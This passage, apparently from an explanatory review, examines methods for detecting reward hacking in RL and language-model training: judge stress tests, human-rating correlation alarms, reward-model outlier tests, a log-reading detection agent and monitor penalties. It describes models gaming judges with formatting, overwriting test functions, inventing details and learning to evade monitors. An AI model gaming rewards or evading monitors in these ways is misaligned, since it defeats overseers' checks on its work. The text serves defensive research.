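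A year later, the same three researchers published an expanded version of the study, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), in which they examined 50 of the system's false alarms and 50 of its misses. They attributed 42% of the false alarms to useful exploration and 28% to noisy rewards. In one example of useful exploration, a simulated cheetah started running backwards early in training, which set off an alarm but eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency. Among the misses, 38% were subtle cases below the detector's threshold, and 22% were changes too gradual for window-based detection to catch.

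### How solid are the reward-only results?

The results for the two reward-only detectors come from very few cases. Specification gaming, proxy optimization and objective misalignment make up 89.7% of the hacking that the experts found. About 459 of the labelled episodes were hacked, so if each has one label, only about 47 were tampering, exploitation or wireheading. Even if all 47 were tampering, a recall of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, whereas the 2026 version gives a margin of about 4 points.

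The tampering detector's reported precision of 72.1% is also hard to explain. Its threshold is the 90th percentile of the anomaly scores in the training data, so it should flag about 10% of similar episodes, or 216 of the 2,156. At most 47 of those alarms could be true cases of tampering, which would give a precision of no more than 22%.

### Adding human ratings

Most of the 2026 version is about language models, which Akter and colleagues trained on four tasks, such as summarizing text and following instructions, with another language model as the judge. Three people labelled 1,200 pairs of responses. The researchers call an output gamed if it exploits a weakness of the judge, for example by using bullet points and headings to make repetitive content look better.

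They combined three detectors: a stress test of the judge, a check on whether its scores still agree with people's, and a check for invalid reasoning. The stress test rewrites an answer in two ways, changing the format but not the content and then the content but not the format. Each time, it measures how much the judge's score falls. It then calculates:

G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

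The method flags an answer if G is above a threshold, usually 0.6. In the paper's example of a legitimate answer, the format effect is 0.08 and the content effect is 0.15, so G is 0.35. In its example of a gamed answer, the effects are 0.31 and −0.12, so G is 1.63. This is well above the threshold, but it is also outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper gives for G. As with shares of reward, G can fall outside this range when one part is negative.

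The check on agreement with people is a statistical alarm that fires when the drop in correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings exceeds a baseline mean by two standard deviations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first of ten checkpoints to 0.61 at the last. The alarm fired at the fourth checkpoint, after a drop of 0.15.

That timing conflicts with the paper's protocol, which uses checkpoints 1 to 5 to set the baseline and starts monitoring at checkpoint 6. If the mean and standard deviation came from those five checkpoints, none of them could have set off the alarm, because the highest possible z-score in a group of five is 1.79, below the threshold of 2. Five checkpoints are also too few to give a reliable baseline for later checks. If the values are independent and normally distributed, each later checkpoint has about a 7% chance of a false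 alarm, instead of the 2.3% that a threshold of two standard deviations would normally give.

The correlation can fall even when the model isn't gaming the judge. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the human rating plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.65. The correlation is then 1 / √(1² + 0.65²), or 0.84. If training makes the answers more uniform and halves the spread of the human ratings, the correlation falls to 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.65²), or 0.61. The fall matches the experiment's, but the judge is as accurate as before and no answer is gamed. It therefore helps to check whether the average human rating is falling too.

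The researchers collected human preferences and report that their alarms came a median of three checkpoints before the model's win rate (how often people preferred its outputs) fell below 50%. But they also report a win rate of 52.1% for the models trained without any intervention, so it is unclear how general the decline was.

Human ratings also cost money, and updating the correlation requires new ones. Small samples make the correlation noisy. A fall from 0.84 to 0.69 is about 2.6 standard errors with 100 rated answers at each of two checkpoints, but only about 1.2 with 25 at each.

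The best evidence that the ratings are worth collecting comes from a test on kinds of gaming unrelated to format. The table shows recall for two of the detectors and the full system.

| Kind of gaming | Stress test | Correlation with human ratings | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
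| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test works only when someone has guessed the judge's weakness and designed a rewrite to expose it. Human ratings can reveal a weakness nobody anticipated, but only if the raters notice it. An invented citation, for example, will fool a rater who doesn't look it up. The recall figures also lack false-alarm rates for the same cases, so they don't show how many legitimate answers the correlation alarm would flag.

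### Figures that disagree

The headline results for language models, 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, are for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in the paper's main results. The row labelled "overall" repeats these figures, although the eight rows average 72.0% precision and 75.6% recall. When the researchers removed parts of the system to measure each one's contribution, they reported 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the complete system, which is probably closer to its real performance.

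The reported recall figures for different thresholds are also inconsistent. Raising the threshold can't increase the number of outputs flagged, so recall can't rise, but the reported recall increases from 75.2% at a threshold of 0.5 to 78.6% at 0.6, before falling to 64.1% at 0.8. Elsewhere, the paper gives the precision and recall listed here for 0.5 as the results for 0.6, so the researchers may have combined figures from different datasets.

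The paper reports a false-positive rate (the share of legitimate outputs flagged) of 6.2% in one place and 5.1% in another, with the same precision and recall. For a looser version of the stress test, it reports a false-positive rate of 14.8%, a recall of 82.1% and a precision of 68.2%. But if 17% of outputs are gamed, as in the main results, that false-positive rate and recall imply a precision of only about 53%.

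For these reasons, small differences between the reported scores, such as the 4-point drop in F1 when the researchers removed the stress test, deserve little weight, though the method may still work.

### When hacking is rare, most alarms are false

Precision depends on how common hacking is (its base rate), so a precision measured in an experiment may not apply elsewhere. The share of alarms that are true is:

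base rate × recall / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with the reported recall of 78.6% and false-positive rate of 6.2% checks 10,000 outputs, 1% of which are gamed. It flags 79 of the 100 gamed outputs and about 614 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so 79 of its 693 alarms, or 11%, are true. If 17% of the outputs were gamed, 72% of the alarms would be true.

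A stricter threshold helps, but not enough when hacking is very rare. The last column uses the reported recall of 64.1% at a threshold of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1.7%. That rate follows from the reported precision of 88.3% if 17% of outputs are gamed.

| Outputs that are gamed | True alarms, threshold 0.6 | True alarms, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 72% | 88% |
| 5% | 40% | 66% |
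| 1% | 11% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

Early warning is hardest because a new hack starts out rare, so nearly all the alarms on individual outputs are false at the stage when the hack would be easiest to stop.

A second, independent signal can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose people review the 693 flagged outputs in the example, and they catch 80% of the gamed outputs but wrongly flag 5% of the legitimate ones. If their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, 63 gamed outputs and 31 legitimate ones remain, so 67% of the final alarms are true. Recall falls, however, because the two checks together catch only 63 of the 100 gamed outputs. The improvement will be smaller if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the detector, for example because both tend to flag long answers.

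Engineers can also count alarms across a batch. Akter and colleagues intervene only when the detector flags more than 10% of a batch. With a false-positive rate of 6.2%, a batch of 100 independent outputs with no reward hacking has about a 5% chance of exceeding this limit. For a batch of 500, the chance is well below 0.1%. The average flagged share passes 10% when about 5% of outputs involve reward hacking, so the rule can detect a spreading hack without relying on any single alarm, but it will usually miss one that stays below 5%.

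The rule for batches assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. If a model starts using a harmless new phrase that the detector wrongly flags, many legitimate outputs could trigger alarms at once.

An alarm on a reward log usually applies to a whole training run, so its reliability depends on what share of runs develop a hack. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers have an alarm that catches 80% of hacked runs and has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each healthy run, which is the rate for an alarm level based on 19 reference runs. If one run in 20 is hacked, 46% of the runs with an alarm are hacked, and this rises to 94% if half of all runs are hacked. An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence of hacking when the training recipe is known to produce hacks often.

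### Looking inside the reward model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people would like an answer. A reward log records only the reward model's final score, but the reward model also computes a long list of numbers that represents the answer. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for outliers in this list.

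Their reward model, InfoRM, learns to discard information that doesn't help to predict human preferences. They run it on answers written before reinforcement learning and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the resulting representations. For a new answer with representation s, they calculate:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

D² is a squared z-score when the list has one number, and for longer lists it also accounts for how the numbers vary together. If the representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value. The researchers flag an answer if its p-value is below 0.01. For a list of ten numbers, for example, healthy answers have an average D² of 10, and 1% of them exceed 23.2.

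In experiments with four language models, hacked answers were much farther from the baseline than normal ones, which stayed close to it even after reinforcement learning. The test should therefore avoid flagging ordinary progress, which is the usual problem with frozen baselines.

The method has no independent measure of quality, but it adds information about how the reward model arrived at a score, so two answers with the same reward can have very different distances. The researchers relied on GPT-4 to label hacked answers using common patterns of hacking, so the results may not apply to unfamiliar exploits. They also didn't find the same outliers in a standard reward model, so developers would need to train InfoRM or a similar model to use the method.

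The base-rate problem also remains. If 1% of answers are hacked and the test catches all of them, about half of its alarms are still false. Miao and colleagues therefore also track the proportion of answers flagged. A rise from 1% to 10% would be good evidence that something had changed, even if no one could be sure about any particular answer.

### Finding when hacking began

Engineers who discover a hack need to know when it started so that they can return to an earlier copy of the model. In their experiments with planted quirks, Wang and colleagues could find this point with simple thresholds because they had the judge's ordinary score without the bonus. They took the first training step at which the gap between the total reward and the ordinary score was large and the quirk was common among high-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common step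 as the reference.

They then built a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing the log. It had the prompts, the answers, the scoring criteria and the total reward, but not the ordinary score. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what the model being trained was exploiting, and narrowed down when the exploit began.

The best version of the agent found the start of hacking in all six test runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Most of that error came from one run in which the model learned to exploit a preferred format, where the agent was 82 steps late. The exploit spread unusually slowly in that run, and its starting point varied by up to 142 steps depending on which of the researchers' thresholds was used.

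The agent did well without an independent measure of quality, but it could read the answers. Access to the reward seems to have helped little. A simpler monitor that judged each step separately missed the hack in three of the six runs, with or without the score. In the three runs where it found the hack, its total error was 217 steps without the score and 300 with it.

All six runs contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. An agent that always reported a hack and was good at guessing when it started would have done just as well. The researchers also trained two models that never learned the planted quirk, and runs like those would test whether the agent can correctly report that nothing is wrong.

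### Hacking or harmless change?

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* directly tests whether logs can be used to distinguish hacking from other changes. A half-billion-parameter language model plays Wordle, guessing a hidden word and learning after each guess which letters are right. The flawed reward gives credit for correct letters, so the model can get a higher reward by collecting them over several turns than by solving the puzzle quickly.

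Seven attempts to produce a hack through reinforcement learning failed, and several made the model better at the game. The experiment therefore trained models to imitate a scripted cheat. The strongest of these hackers solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from, but its score on a measure that also rewards speed fell from 0.245 to 0.207. An engineer who used the solve rate as the independent measure of quality would have concluded that the hacker was an improvement.

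The log-based tests used neither measure of quality. They compared the probability of each recorded move under the old policy with its probability under the new one, and weighted each game by the ratio. If a few games get nearly all the weight, the log says little about the new policy. The effective sample size measures this:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Four games with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and 97, it is only 1.06.

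The effective sample size, as a share of the log, was 0.00 for every confirmed hacker the experiment tested this way. It was 0.03 for the best honest improver, which was also too low to count as reliable. Both values were low because the new policies had moved far from the old one. In a comparison with a harmless policy whose weights varied by a similar amount, none of six diagnostics passed a test, fixed in advance, for being specific to hacking.

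A simpler statistic, the share of moves that the old policy would almost never have made, looked more promising. It was at most 5% for harmless policies, 12% for a policy that was merely bad and 15% to 16% for the hackers. The experiment used one random seed and one small game, and it didn't include a harmless policy with very different habits, which might have scored as high as a hacker. Like rlwatch's warning about a drifting mean, a high share is a reason to look at the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model is hacking.

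### When alarms change the reward

Some teams use a detector to penalize the agent during training, so the detector's mistakes affect what the agent learns. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a language model that solved programming problems and could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The monitors examined the model's answers or its internal activity while it wrote them, not the reward log.

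The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented hacking and preserved the model's ability to solve problems at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

Random mistakes do limited damage because the model can't predict them, so only the average penalty matters. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running. The researchers' figures fit a penalty of 3 points. With a 90% accurate monitor, cheating averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. A model that solves 35% of problems honestly averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points, minus 0.3 for false alarms, so honest attempts score higher at 1.25. With a 70% accurate monitor, cheating averages 1.4 points and honest attempts average 0.65. Cheating scores higher when accuracy is below about 83%.

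Real monitors make systematic mistakes. If a monitor consistently misses one kind of hack, training will favour that hack because it goes unpenalised. Models can also learn to evade a monitor that affects their reward, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. In another experiment, a model writing biographies earned more reward by inventing details. The monitor had caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged.

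A penalty for departing from a target mix has the same weakness. It would discourage some exploits, but the robot's repeated deliveries in an empty car park match the 70/30 target, so they would earn as much reward as before.

Wong and colleagues recommend a low threshold for monitors used in training, even though it causes more false alarms. In their tests, monitors with low recall did not stop the model from learning to hack. Each false alarm from such a monitor only gets one answer penalized or discarded, so the advice doesn't apply to alarms that stop a whole run.
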